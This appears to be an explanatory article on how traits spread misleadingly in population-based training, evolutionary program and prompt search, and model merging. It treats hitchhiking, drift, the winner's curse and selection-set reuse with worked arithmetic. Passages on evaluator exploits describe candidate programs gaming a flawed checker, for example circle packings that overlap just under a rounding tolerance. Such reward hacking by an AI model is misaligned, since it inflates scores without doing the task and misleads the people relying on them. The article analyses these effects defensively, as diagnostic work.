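# Confounded Selection in Population-Based Training and Evolutionary Model Search

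## How models are selected, and when a trait's spread misleads

Population-based training and evolutionary model search improve machine-learning systems by keeping a population of candidates, scoring each one, copying those that score well, and discarding those that score poorly. The candidates may be neural networks partway through training, computer programs, prompts (written instructions for a language model), or recipes for blending existing models. The score, called fitness, is a proxy for how well a candidate does the intended task, which is what the designers want done.

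Suppose an engineer trains twenty networks to play a video game. Each has its own learning rate, which sets how far one training step moves the network's weights, and three of the twenty start with a low one. Every few hours, the engineer's software scores all twenty and overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest. By the end of the week, every network has a low learning rate and the average game score has gone up. The low learning rate may have helped the networks learn the game. But one of the three may have started with better weights by chance, and its learning rate may have spread only because the software copied it along with those weights. The engineer can't tell which happened just from seeing that networks with a low rate left more copies.

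The low learning rate is a trait, which is a property that a member's copies can inherit. A line of code, a pattern in the weights or a recurring behaviour can also be a trait. Confounded selection occurs when a trait spreads for a reason other than its effect on the intended task. An engineer who overlooks this may carry a useless setting into the next project, or may release a program that scored well because of a flaw in the scoring.

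### Population-based training

A network learns its weights from data, but the hyperparameters that govern its training, such as the learning rate, have to be chosen separately. One common approach is to train many networks in parallel with different hyperparameters and keep the best. Another is to train them one after another, using earlier results to choose the next settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two. Population-based training (PBT) starts a population of networks in parallel, with random weights and hyperparameters, and lets them copy one another during training. Each member of the population goes through the following cycle at its own pace.

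1. The member trains by gradient descent under its current hyperparameters. In symbols, θ ← step(θ | h), where θ stands for the weights and h for the hyperparameters.
2. The software scores the weights: p ← eval(θ). For a game-playing agent, p is the average return over several episodes; for a translation model it may be performance on a validation set.
3. Once the member has trained long enough since its last change of hyperparameters, the software compares it with the rest. A weak member gives up its weights and hyperparameters and takes over those of a stronger one. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit", a name that has nothing to do with exploiting a flaw.
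4. A member that has just copied another alters the copied hyperparameters, either by a small random perturbation or by a fresh draw from the original range. This is the "explore" step. Training then resumes.

At the end the procedure returns the weights with the highest score in the population.

The scoring function takes only the weights as its input, so hyperparameters are never scored directly. The software copies a hyperparameter because of the weights it is paired with, and those weights carry the effects of every setting used along the member's lineage, the chain of ancestors behind it. A learning rate that arrived one round ago can therefore be copied because of a week of training under other rates. The method is also "inherently greedy", as Jaderberg and colleagues put it. It copies whatever is ahead now, and may replace a member whose settings would have produced better results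 later.

The same paper illustrates its method with a toy problem. The true objective is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both weights are zero. The two workers can follow only the slope of 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), so a worker with h = (1, 0) shrinks θ₀ and leaves θ₁ alone, while a worker with h = (0, 1) does the reverse. Both start from (0.9, 0.9), and by symmetry neither setting has an advantage. If the (1, 0) worker happens to be slightly ahead when the two are compared, the other worker copies it, and both then have h = (1, 0), apart from any perturbation. But θ₀ is already small by this point, so most of the remaining gain would come from shrinking θ₁, which the lost setting (0, 1) would have done.

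### Searching over programs and prompts

In a program search the members are pieces of code, and a language model supplies the variation. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the pattern that many later systems follow. The user provides a complete program, which may be very crude, marks the blocks that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats a short loop:

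1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with several other programs that serve as "inspirations".
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. The language model replies with a list of edits, each giving a stretch of code to find and a replacement for it.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluation function scores the child, and the child enters the database with its score.

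The database favours good programs as future parents. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. Novikov and colleagues also let the user score programs in stages, with a small-scale trial first and then tests in order of difficulty, so that a child program reaches the main tests only if it does well on the earlier ones.

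A program's fitness can depend on when it appears in a run. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly ran AlphaEvolve in "search mode", where each program in the population searches for a mathematical object. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve on it. Programs that explore broadly may therefore score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments may score best later. A trait that dominates the population by the end might have scored badly at the start.

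Prompt search evolves written instructions instead of programs. A language model carries out a set of tasks under each candidate prompt, and the quality of its answers is the prompt's fitness. Program search and prompt search can also run together. AlphaEvolve can optionally evolve the instructions in its own prompts, storing those instructions in a separate database.

Lineage is a less reliable guide here than in PBT. A child has one recorded parent, but it may also take code from the inspirations, and the language model may write a trick it already knew in two unrelated branches. Two programs can therefore share a line of code without inheriting it from a common ancestor. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, use the term "search trace" for a record detailed enough to distinguish such cases, with every program, score, parent-child link,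 prompt and choice of model. They point out that a run's best score may reflect new algorithmic structure, the retuning of an old strategy, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator, and the score alone does not show which.

### Searching over merges

Model merging combines the weights of existing models into a new model without further training. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba et al., 2024) uses an evolutionary search to determine how much of each model to use. Its recipes are of two types, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls parameter space and data flow space. A recipe in parameter space sets the proportions in which the models' weights are mixed. A recipe in data flow space sets the route an input takes through the layers, which may repeat a layer or pass from one model's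 layers to another's.

Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *Mergenetic*, a software library for such searches. It begins with a population of random recipes, each a short list of numbers. The software builds the merged model that each recipe specifies and scores it on a set of questions. It then picks parents by score, crosses their numbers, mutates the results, and repeats for a fixed number of generations. The sample code uses ten recipes per generation, two numbers per recipe and fifty iterations. Scoring a recipe requires running a whole language model on every question, so the library lets users score on a small subset, which has 100 questions in one demonstration.

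When the search is over, the library rebuilds the best merges and runs them on an unseen test set. Minut and colleagues also describe the fitness questions as a "held-out validation dataset", which can mislead. The search did not train the merged models on those questions, but it scored models on them in every generation. That makes them a selection set, meaning the items on which the procedure computes fitness. Strictly, a held-out set contains only items that are not used for selection, tuning or feedback during the search. By this standard, a validation set that PBT uses for its copying decisions is also a selection set. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items.

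### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Philosophers of biology address the engineer's puzzle by distinguishing selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait when individuals with the trait are on average fitter than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Elliott Sober introduced the distinction in the 1980s using a child's toy, described by Luque (2016) in *From Toys to Games*. The toy is a stack of platforms with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start on the top platform, and the smallest balls happen to be the green ones. When the toy is shaken, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but the toy selects for smallness, since the small balls would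 reach the bottom whatever their color.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits over the other when exactly the same organisms have both. For example, every animal whose heart pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, accepted that selection of one trait is then selection of the other, but held that there is still a fact about which trait causes the advantage, and that experiments can reveal it. An experimenter could muffle the noise without affecting the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which animals suffer. Geneticists do this when they knock out one gene, then its neighbour, then both. Engineers are better placed than most biologists to run such experiments, because they can save every ancestor and edit it afterwards. If the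 two traits were always together in the original run, its scores alone cannot show which one mattered.

Luque objects that the toy represents selection poorly because it only removes balls and never copies them. In his alternative game, each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one, so blue balls take over the screen even though no red ball ever dies. A program database that keeps most of its old members is closer to Luque's game, while PBT copies and removes models in one step, since every copy overwrites a model that performed worse. For either procedure, we need to explain why the trait's share of the population rose.

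Model populations have a complication that the toy lacks. Sober's "selection for" concerns what causes reproduction, which in a model population is the fitness score. Suppose a program exploits a flaw in its evaluator. The exploit raises the program's score and so causes it to be copied. There is then selection for the exploit in Sober's sense, even though the program does the intended task no better. Showing that a trait improved performance on the task therefore requires showing both that the trait raised fitness and that the higher fitness reflected better performance.

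### Five rival explanations

A trait can spread through hitchhiking or chance even if it doesn't improve fitness. Even a trait that does raise fitness may not improve performance on the task, because the fitness measure may be a poor proxy, the trait may exploit a flaw in the evaluator, or the evaluation data may be contaminated. Several of these problems can occur in the same run.

Hitchhiking means that a trait spreads because members inherit it together with another trait that raises fitness. The engineer's low learning rate may have spread because it was inherited with good weights, as a harmless gene can spread because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome. The engineer can test this by continuing training from one saved set of weights under several learning rates and checking whether the low rate does any better. Scores on held-out items would not test this, because the combination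 of weights and learning rate may really be better even if the learning rate contributes nothing.

A trait can spread by chance. Drift is change in a trait's frequency caused by luck in which members get copied, and it can carry a trait through an entire small population even if all members are equally good. Noisy scores add to this luck, because a network that plays five games may get five easy ones. Noise also produces the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring candidate's score to overstate its true quality. If the engineer gives each of the twenty networks a meaningless colour tag that copies inherit, one colour may well take over eventually. A null run is a run through the same pipeline in which the effect under study is absent by construction. If the effect is real, the low learning rate should take over in more of the repeated runs than a tag with the same starting share.

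A proxy differs from the task when designers measure fitness on something that takes less compute than what they want, such as an hour of training instead of a week, or a small model instead of a large one. A low learning rate might make a network settle quickly and look good after an hour, but perform worse than the others after a week. Designers can check for this by running the full task with and without the trait. If the advantage disappears or reverses, the trait helped only on the proxy.

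An evaluator exploit scores well by using a flaw in the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. For example, a checker for programs that pack circles into a square without overlap might ignore overlaps below some rounding tolerance. A program that overlaps every circle by slightly less than the tolerance will then beat all valid packings. The score itself is wrong here, whereas a proxy is an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. Testing the program on new packing problems with the same checker would not expose the exploit, but a second checker with exact arithmetic would. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system in which a second agent reviews candidate programs and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function before they can enter the database, though any exploit the reviewer misses can still spread.

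Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If one of the models available for merging was trained on the benchmark's questions and answers, recipes that give it more weight will score higher, and the search will favour them. Because the leak happened before the search began, items the search never used may also have leaked, so even a strict held-out set from the same benchmark can show the same false gain. Contamination would show up as a drop in score on new questions of equal difficulty, written after the model's training data were collected, while the scores of uncontaminated models stay steady.

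## Theory: why a trait can spread without improving performance

Biologists worked out most of the mathematics of how traits spread for animals and plants, but most of it applies to any population in which some members leave more copies than others, including the engineer's twenty networks. We can use it to calculate how far a useless trait should spread, and how large a gain a search will appear to produce when it has found almost no real improvement.

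### The Price equation

George Price was a chemist and science journalist who later took up evolutionary theory. His equation splits the change in a population's average into a part due to who gets copied and a part due to changes in the copies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, and z̄ is the population average. For a trait that a model either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share of models that have it. The quantity w is the number of copies a parent leaves, divided by the average number per parent, so w averages 1. A model that survives unchanged counts as a copy of itself. Biologists call w fitness, but in a model search that word already means the score, so "copy number" is clearer. Δz is the trait's average value among a parent's copies minus its value in the parent.

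The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when models with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E(w Δz), averages the changes in the trait that occur during copying, giving more weight to parents with more copies.

Suppose parent i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population. After copying, its descendants make up a fraction qᵢwᵢ, and their average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The new population average is therefore Σqᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtracting the old average, Σqᵢzᵢ, gives (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + Σqᵢwᵢ Δzᵢ. The bracketed difference equals the covariance of w and z, because w averages 1, and the last sum is the transmission term.

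Suppose ten models differ in a skill A, and each leaves w = 1 + A copies. Four of them also have a trait T, such as restating the question before answering, that does not affect the score.

| Models | Skill A | Copies w | Trait T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +1 | 2 | yes |
| 3–4 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 5–8 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 9–10 | −1 | 0 | no |

The ten parents leave ten copies, six of them from models 1–4, so T rises from 40% of the population to 60%. The covariance gives the same increase: the average of w × T is 0.6, the average of w is 1 and the average of T is 0.4, so Cov(w, T) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The transmission term is zero because the copies are perfect. In Sober's terms, there is selection of T but not selection for T.

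If later rounds follow the same rule, T climbs to 71%, then to 82%, and approaches 100% as the descendants of models 1 and 2 replace the rest. The Price equation alone could not have forecast this because, as Gardner stresses, it is an identity that restates a change that has already happened. A forecast needs extra assumptions, such as the rule w = 1 + A and the inheritance of skill. Biologists call this limitation "dynamical insufficiency". *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* explains that the covariance may differ in the next generation, and in this example it falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

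Mutation works through the transmission term. If one of model 1's two copies lost T, the term would be −0.1 and T would reach only 50%. The term can also be positive. If all ten models leave one copy each, and a language model rewriting the copies adds T to one of the six that lacked it, T again reaches 50%, but the covariance is zero. Program search is exposed to this effect because a language model tends to add certain features to the programs it edits. A comment style or library it often uses can spread through a database even if programs containing it never scored higher.

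None of this arithmetic refers to causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the same result for genes that take the value 0 or 1, where the change in a gene's frequency equals its covariance with fitness. He adds that such decompositions are purely algebraic. They have a causal meaning only when someone specifies a what-if comparison, such as the same ten models with T removed and everything else unchanged.

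### Accounting for a second trait

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to study several traits at once. For the ten models, their method amounts to fitting the equation

w = α + β_A A + β_T T + ε

by ordinary least squares. Each coefficient β estimates how much the copy number changes with one trait while the other measured traits stay fixed, and ε is whatever the traits leave unexplained. One of their examples used bugs that Arnold had collected on the shores of Lake Michigan after a storm. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reports the coefficients: −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for the size of the thorax, per standard deviation of each. A biologist who measured only overall size might have missed that its parts pulled in opposite directions.

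For the ten models the fit is exact, since w equals 1 + A. The coefficient on A is 1 and the coefficient on T is 0. The covariance that carried T to 60% also splits into a direct and an indirect part:

Cov(w, T) = β_T Var(T) + β_A Cov(A, T) = 0 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

All of T's rise comes from the indirect part, that is, from the company T keeps.

Now suppose nobody recorded A. A regression of w on T alone has the slope Cov(w, T)/Var(T) = 0.2/0.24 = 0.83, which is the difference between the average of 1.5 copies left by models with T and the 0.67 left by models without it. An engineer with only these figures might conclude that T adds 0.83 copies, when it adds none. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because a million models in the same proportions would still give a slope of 0.83, with a tiny error bar.

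A poor measurement of A helps only partly. Suppose the engineer estimates skill from a short quiz whose random error has the same variance as skill, 0.4. In a large population with the proportions above, the coefficients are then 0.53 on T and 0.37 on the quiz score. The quiz captures part of the skill, and the coefficient on T includes some of the rest.

Biologists face the same problem when they estimate selection by regression, because the coefficients are biased estimates of causal effects if the model omits confounders. *The Effect of Unmeasured Confounders* (Walker, 2014) simulated traits with known effects, left some of them out of the regression, and compared the estimates with the known values. Svensson describes a hypothetical case in which male birds in good condition grow long tails and also attract more mates. A regression that omits condition would show selection for long tails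 even if females ignored them. Because of this bias, critics of the method in the 1980s proposed treating every estimated coefficient as a provisional hypothesis to be tested by experiment. Malte Andersson had already done such an experiment on long-tailed widowbirds in Africa. He cut and glued the males' tails to change their length, and found that longer tails did raise mating success.

Adding more variables can also mislead. In a model search, everything that affects copying does so through the fitness score, so a regression that includes the score will give every other trait a coefficient near zero, including traits that raised the score. Svensson discusses the biological equivalent, where body shape affects feeding rate and only feeding rate affects survival. Similarly, the zero coefficient on T in the ten models shows that T does not affect copying except through skill, but not whether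 T affects skill. We know that T is a passenger only because we built the example that way. If restating the question had made models 1 and 2 more skilful, the data in the table would be the same and the coefficient on T would still be zero.

An engineer cannot isolate T's effect by measuring and controlling for every other difference between the networks. A regression on twenty networks can estimate at most twenty coefficients, including the constant, while any two networks may differ in millions of weights. If all the networks with T descend from one ancestor, they also share most of its other traits, so counting them as separate observations overstates the evidence.

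### Hitchhiking when software copies whole models

Genetic algorithms are an older kind of evolutionary search, usually over strings of bits. The software scores the strings, picks parents by score, and makes each child by joining pieces of two parents and occasionally flipping a bit at random. Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed a test problem called the Royal Road to suit this procedure. In its usual form, a string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight, and it earns points for each block that is all ones. Different strings should complete different blocks, and joining pieces of them should produce a string with all eight blocks complete.

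The problem turned out to be unusually hard for genetic algorithms, although simple hill-climbing solves it easily. Meadows, Riddle and colleagues recount in *Evaluating the Seeding Genetic Algorithm* that Forrest and Mitchell attributed this to hitchhiking. A random string has only about a 3% chance of containing a complete block, so the first string that has one leaves many copies. The copies also inherit its other 56 bits, most of which are no use. Meanwhile, strings with different blocks may die out. Once the first string's descendants fill the population, recombining two of them cannot correct a bit that is wrong in both.

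Meadows and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the lost material available. Before the search begins, their software scores thousands of random strings and stores some of the above-average ones in a pool. During the search, a string from the pool sometimes replaces a parent. The standard algorithm needed about 257 generations to solve the Royal Road. With a pool of 50 strings, the best setting needed about 88, including the work of building the pool. To test whether variety alone would help, they also replaced parents at the same rate with fresh random strings instead of strings from the pool. Only 676 of 1,000 runs finished, and those took 556 generations on average, because the population lacked complete blocks and random bits rarely supplied them.

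That algorithm could mix its parents, which generally breaks up chance associations. Suppose each child takes its skill from one of two randomly paired parents and, independently, takes T from one of the two. Half the children get both from the same parent and keep the old association, while the other half get them from unrelated parents. Setting selection aside, Cov(A, T) therefore halves in each generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of it is left. T would soon stop spreading through its association with skill. When software copies whole models, the covariance does not decay at all, and T spreads along with the skill until it takes over the population.

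A passenger can spread even if it is harmful. Suppose T reduces the number of copies each carrier leaves by 0.3. Models 1 and 2 then leave 1.7 copies each, models 3 and 4 leave 0.7 each, and the other counts stay the same. T still rises from 40% to 55%, because 4.8 of the 8.8 copies carry it. The skilled models would do better without T, but because models are copied whole, only a mutation can remove it.

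Mixing also lets a population combine improvements that arise in different members. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* explains that favourable mutations almost always arise separately, so recombination has to bring them together. Without recombination, the lineages that carry them compete, and when one lineage wins, the other's improvement is lost. Geneticists call this the Hill–Robertson effect. It matters even in large populations when many traits are under selection.

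PBT is close to the extreme case because its "exploit" step copies whole networks. If the leading network differs from the rest in one useful property and a thousand useless ones, all 1,001 spread together and have the same covariance with copying. The "explore" step weakens the link between a learning rate and the weights it came with, slowly if it only adjusts the rate and immediately if it draws a new one, but it doesn't separate one part of the weights from another. Program search and searches over merging recipes allow more mixing.

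### Takeover by luck

Suppose next that all N members are equally good, that k of them carry T, and that chance alone decides which members get copied. No copy gains or loses T. Lineages die out by chance and never return, so eventually every living member descends from just one of the original N members. By symmetry, each original member has probability 1/N of being that ancestor. T spreads to the whole population if the ancestor is one of the k carriers, which happens with probability k/N.

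The Price equation leads to the same result. Each member leaves one copy on average, so the expected copy number has no covariance with T, and the expected share of T stays at k/N. But the actual share must end at 0 or 1. If it ends at 1 with probability u, the expected final share is u, and so u = k/N. This argument depends on using expected copy numbers, which, as Gardner notes, removes chance from the selection term. An engineer who instead uses the actual copy numbers from a round in which T spread by chance will find a positive covariance and may mistake it for selection.

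A low learning rate that starts in three of twenty networks has a 15% probability of taking over by luck alone. Small populations also reach takeover or loss quickly. If each round draws twenty successors at random from the current members, a standard approximation gives an average of about 17 rounds before the trait has either taken over or vanished. A version of PBT that replaces only the weakest few networks per round would take longer.

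This result can also apply when the networks are not equally good. Suppose one of the twenty founders is so much better than the others that it is certain to win, and the engineer gives T to three founders at random. The winner carries T with probability 3/20, so a useless trait is as likely to take over by hitchhiking as by drift, although strong selection makes it happen sooner. If the founders differ in a hundred useless traits, each assigned at random to three of the twenty, an average of fifteen of those traits will end up in every member. A neutral population can therefore serve as a practical baseline, since a trait's takeovers need another explanation only if they occur in more than k/N of independent runs.

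### The winner's curse

Chance also enters through the scores. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse a search that keeps only one current version of an instruction or program, which they call the incumbent. In each generation a language model proposes K changed versions. The software scores them on the selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the incumbent. For candidate k, their model is

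measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

Δₖ is the true effect of candidate k relative to the incumbent. True effects vary across candidates with mean μ and standard deviation s. All candidates in a generation share the error c because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those questions, every candidate looks better than it is. The error ηₖ is specific to candidate k and has standard deviation e. The true effects and both kinds of error are normally distributed and independent of one another.

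The common error does not affect which candidate comes first. What matters for the ranking is the visible spread between candidates, σ = √(s² + e²), and the fraction of its variance that is real, h² = s²/(s² + e²). Among K candidates, the best measured one will on average stand κσ above the generation's mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. Only the fraction h² of that lead is real, so the lead overstates the truth by

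(1 − h²)σκ.

Animal breeders have long used the same reasoning. In the breeder's equation, the offspring's gain equals h² times the selected parents' advantage, because the rest of that advantage came from the parents' surroundings and is not inherited. On a fresh selection set, c averages zero, so the formula also gives how much the best candidate's measured gain over the incumbent overstates its true gain.

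Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then σ = √20 = 4.47 and h² = 4/20 = 0.2. The best of four candidates scores 4.47 × 1.03 = 4.6 points above the average candidate, and 0.9 points of that lead are real. The table also gives results for more candidates and for less noise.

| Candidates | Noise | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
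|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 points | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 4 points | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 points | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Scoring sixteen candidates on the original questions therefore costs about as much as scoring four on the larger set. The true leads are nearly the same, 1.6 points with sixteen candidates and 1.5 with four, but the overstatement is 6.3 points with sixteen and only 1.5 with four. A designer who cares only about finding good candidates may reasonably spend the money on more of them, but the scores will then be a worse guide to progress.

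### How accepted changes can lower performance

These leads are over the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the proposals lower performance by 3 points on average, with the spread and noise as before. The best of four will then appear to beat the incumbent by an average of 4.6 − 3 = 1.6 points, when it is actually 2.1 points worse. Harmful proposals are common once an instruction is reasonably good. In Hu and Tang's runs, most rewrites after the first were harmful.

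Acceptance adds a further bias, because the search adopts only candidates whose measured gain is positive. Suppose a change lowers performance by 4 points and is scored with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is also 4 points. Its score is right on average, but the search will accept it 16% of the time, when the error favours it by more than 4 points. Among accepted cases, the error averages about 1.53 standard deviations, or 6.1 points, so the average recorded gain is 2.1 points when the true effect is a loss of 4.

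Hu and Tang analyze a simplified extreme case in which all proposals are equally harmful (s = 0 and μ is negative) and the software draws a fresh selection set for every generation. The search adopts a change whenever the best candidate's luck exceeds the harm. If this happens with probability p, performance falls by |μ|p per generation on average, even though every adopted change is measured as a gain.

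Suppose each generation has four candidates, each change lowers true performance by 2 points, and the noise is 4 points. Ignoring the error the candidates share, the largest of the four errors exceeds 2 points 77% of the time, and a change is then accepted. Performance therefore falls by about 1.5 points per generation on average. After ten generations, the log lists seven or eight improvements with reported gains totaling about 25 points, but the system is about 15 points worse. With sixteen candidates, a change would almost always be accepted, and performance would fall by about 2 points per generation. With four candidates and four times as many questions, it would fall by about 1 point per generation.

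An engineer could still notice this decline, because the incumbent gets an unbiased score on a fresh selection set in each generation. Those scores would trend downwards, and only the sum of the reported gains would be misleading.

A stricter rule can prevent the loss. If the average effect of a proposal (μ), the spread of effects (s) and the measurement noise (e) are known, and the noise is independent between candidates, the best Bayesian rule for a single generation is to adopt a change only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². With an average effect of −2 points, a spread of 2 and noise of 4, this threshold is 8 points. Accepting any positive gain is optimal only if proposals have no effect on average. An ordinary one-sided significance test at the 5% level would require a gain of about 6.6 points here, regardless of the quality of the proposals. But the Bayesian rule optimizes only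 one generation ahead and assumes fresh questions. In Hu and Tang's complete runs, which reused their questions, no rule they tested beat accepting any positive gain.

### Reusing the selection set

Most searches score every generation on the same questions, but an ordinary error bar applies to a single candidate that was fixed in advance and not influenced by the questions. Someone who guesses at random on 100 true-or-false questions has an expected score of 50, with a 95% error bar of about 10 points either way.

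Now suppose the guesser can see her scores. She fills in 101 answer sheets at random, submits each one, and reverses all the answers on any sheet that scores below 50. The resulting sheets score 54 on average, since a random sheet typically lands about 4 points above or below 50. She then answers each question by majority vote among the 101 sheets, which combines their small advantages into a final sheet that scores about 79. She still knows nothing, and on 100 new questions she would be back at 50. The error bar of 10 points was correct for any one of her random sheets, but it does not apply to the final sheet because she used the earlier scores to build it.

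An evolutionary search does something similar, because it keeps the members that did well on these particular questions and builds new ones from them. Hu and Tang point out that significance tests fail for the same reasons. A test's stated error rate holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, but not if the candidate was picked as the best of several or the items were reused.

Reusing the selection set also changes which candidates can win. Suppose an incumbent's true accuracy is 70%, but it scores 75% because it happens to suit the selection set. A new candidate that has a true accuracy of 72% and scores 72% loses. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". It may block some harmful changes as well as useful ones, and their theory does not determine the net result. A close relative of the incumbent could win more easily because it would probably answer correctly the same questions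 that the incumbent got right by luck, so reuse may favour traits that preserve this advantage.

Hu and Tang refer to two methods from 2015 that limit the overfitting caused by reuse. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed one of them, the reusable holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, controls what the searcher learns about a hidden set of questions. For each candidate, it compares the average score on a training set with the average on the hidden set. If the two differ by less than a slightly random threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. Otherwise, it returns the hidden average plus random noise. With high probability, every number it returns is within a chosen tolerance of the candidate's true average, even when each candidate depends on all the earlier answers. The number of hidden questions required grows only with the logarithm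 of the number of candidates. However, the guarantee covers only a limited number of cases in which the two averages disagree, and a search that overfits often will reach that limit.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It shows a new score, rounded to a set step η, only when a submission beats the previous best by more than η. Otherwise it keeps showing the old record. If scores run from 0 to 1, the record can change at most 1/η times, so k submissions can produce only a limited number of histories. The hidden set has to be accurate for all of these histories at once, which for n questions adds an error of roughly √(log k/(ηn)) to the rounding error η. Choosing η to balance the two gives a total error of order (log k/n)^(1/3), leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. Halving this bound takes about eight times as many questions, compared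 with four times as many to halve an ordinary error bar.

The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the displayed best score is within that error of the true score of the best submission so far. Submissions that don't beat the displayed best score get no score. PBT has to rank the whole population, so it could not use the Ladder to decide which models to copy, but a team could use the Ladder to report the progress of the run's best model. Both methods keep the published numbers close to the true values, but neither makes the search choose better models.

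### What each result assumes

Model searches often violate at least one of the conditions below.

| Result | Conditions | Common departure |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation | Every copy has an identified parent, or shares of several | A program borrows code from others without a record |
| Lande–Arnold regression, read causally | The regression includes every confounder, measured without error, and no trait acts through another | Engineers know only a few of the ways in which two networks differ |
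| Persistent hitchhiking | Copies inherit whole models, and mutation is slow compared with the takeover | The search mixes parents or redraws hyperparameters |
| Takeover with probability k/N | The trait has no effect on copying, no copy gains or loses it, and it starts in members at random | A language model keeps reintroducing the trait |
| Winner's curse formula | True effects and errors are normal and independent, and the selection set is fresh | A few proposals are disastrous, and the questions are the same in every generation |
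| Steady decline while every change reports a gain | All proposals do equal harm, and neither the harm nor the noise changes over time | Some proposals help, or the harm shrinks as performance falls |
| Reusable holdout and Ladder | The hidden questions are a random sample of the intended ones, and the search learns about them only through the algorithm | Training data include the hidden questions |

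Some departures from normality have a predictable effect. A few very bad proposals increase the spread s, and therefore h², although the candidates near the top may hardly differ. Hu and Tang found that the normal formula then makes scores look more reliable than they are.

The results on noise and reuse also assume that the average score over unlimited questions is the true performance. If a trait raises that average by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the whole increase counts as a true effect in Hu and Tang's model. A larger or fresher selection set would then make the search more likely to adopt the trait.

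## Experiments that compare selection scores with held-out scores

The formulas for the winner's curse refer to a candidate's true quality, which cannot be observed during a search. An experimenter can estimate it by scoring each candidate on the selection set and again on a large held-out set not used in the search. The held-out score is also noisy, with a standard error of about 2 points on 600 items and 12.5 points on 16 when accuracy is near 50%. But the held-out items did not influence which candidate won, so luck on them is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it.

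Experiments can report the gap between the winner's selection and held-out scores, or how much the selection scores overstate the gain from the search. Suppose an instruction for a language model starts with 8 correct answers out of 16 on the selection set (50%) and a held-out accuracy of 54%. After a search, the winning instruction gets 12 out of 16 (75%) and a held-out accuracy of 58%. The gap between its two scores is 17 points. The gain is 25 points on the selection set but 4 points on the held-out set, so the overstatement is 21 points. The overstatement is larger than the gap because the starting instruction had bad luck on the 16 selection questions and scored 4 points below its held-out accuracy, which made the later gain look larger.

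### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang made this comparison with Qwen models, a family of openly released language models. In most runs, a single model both followed an instruction and proposed changes to it. The tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer required, out of 50 types (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages by intent, out of 77 intents (Banking77), and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each run started from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The software scored these on the same selection set in all 20 generations. The held-out set was another 600 items per task.

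In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first generation's rewrites improved on the one-sentence start. In later generations, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. They then split the held-out items in two, picked each generation's best candidate on one part and checked it on the other. When they picked on 16 items, the winner's real lead over its generation was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The theory predicted these fractions well, with an average error across settings and set sizes of 0.06 assuming normally distributed effects and 0.03 using their actual distribution.

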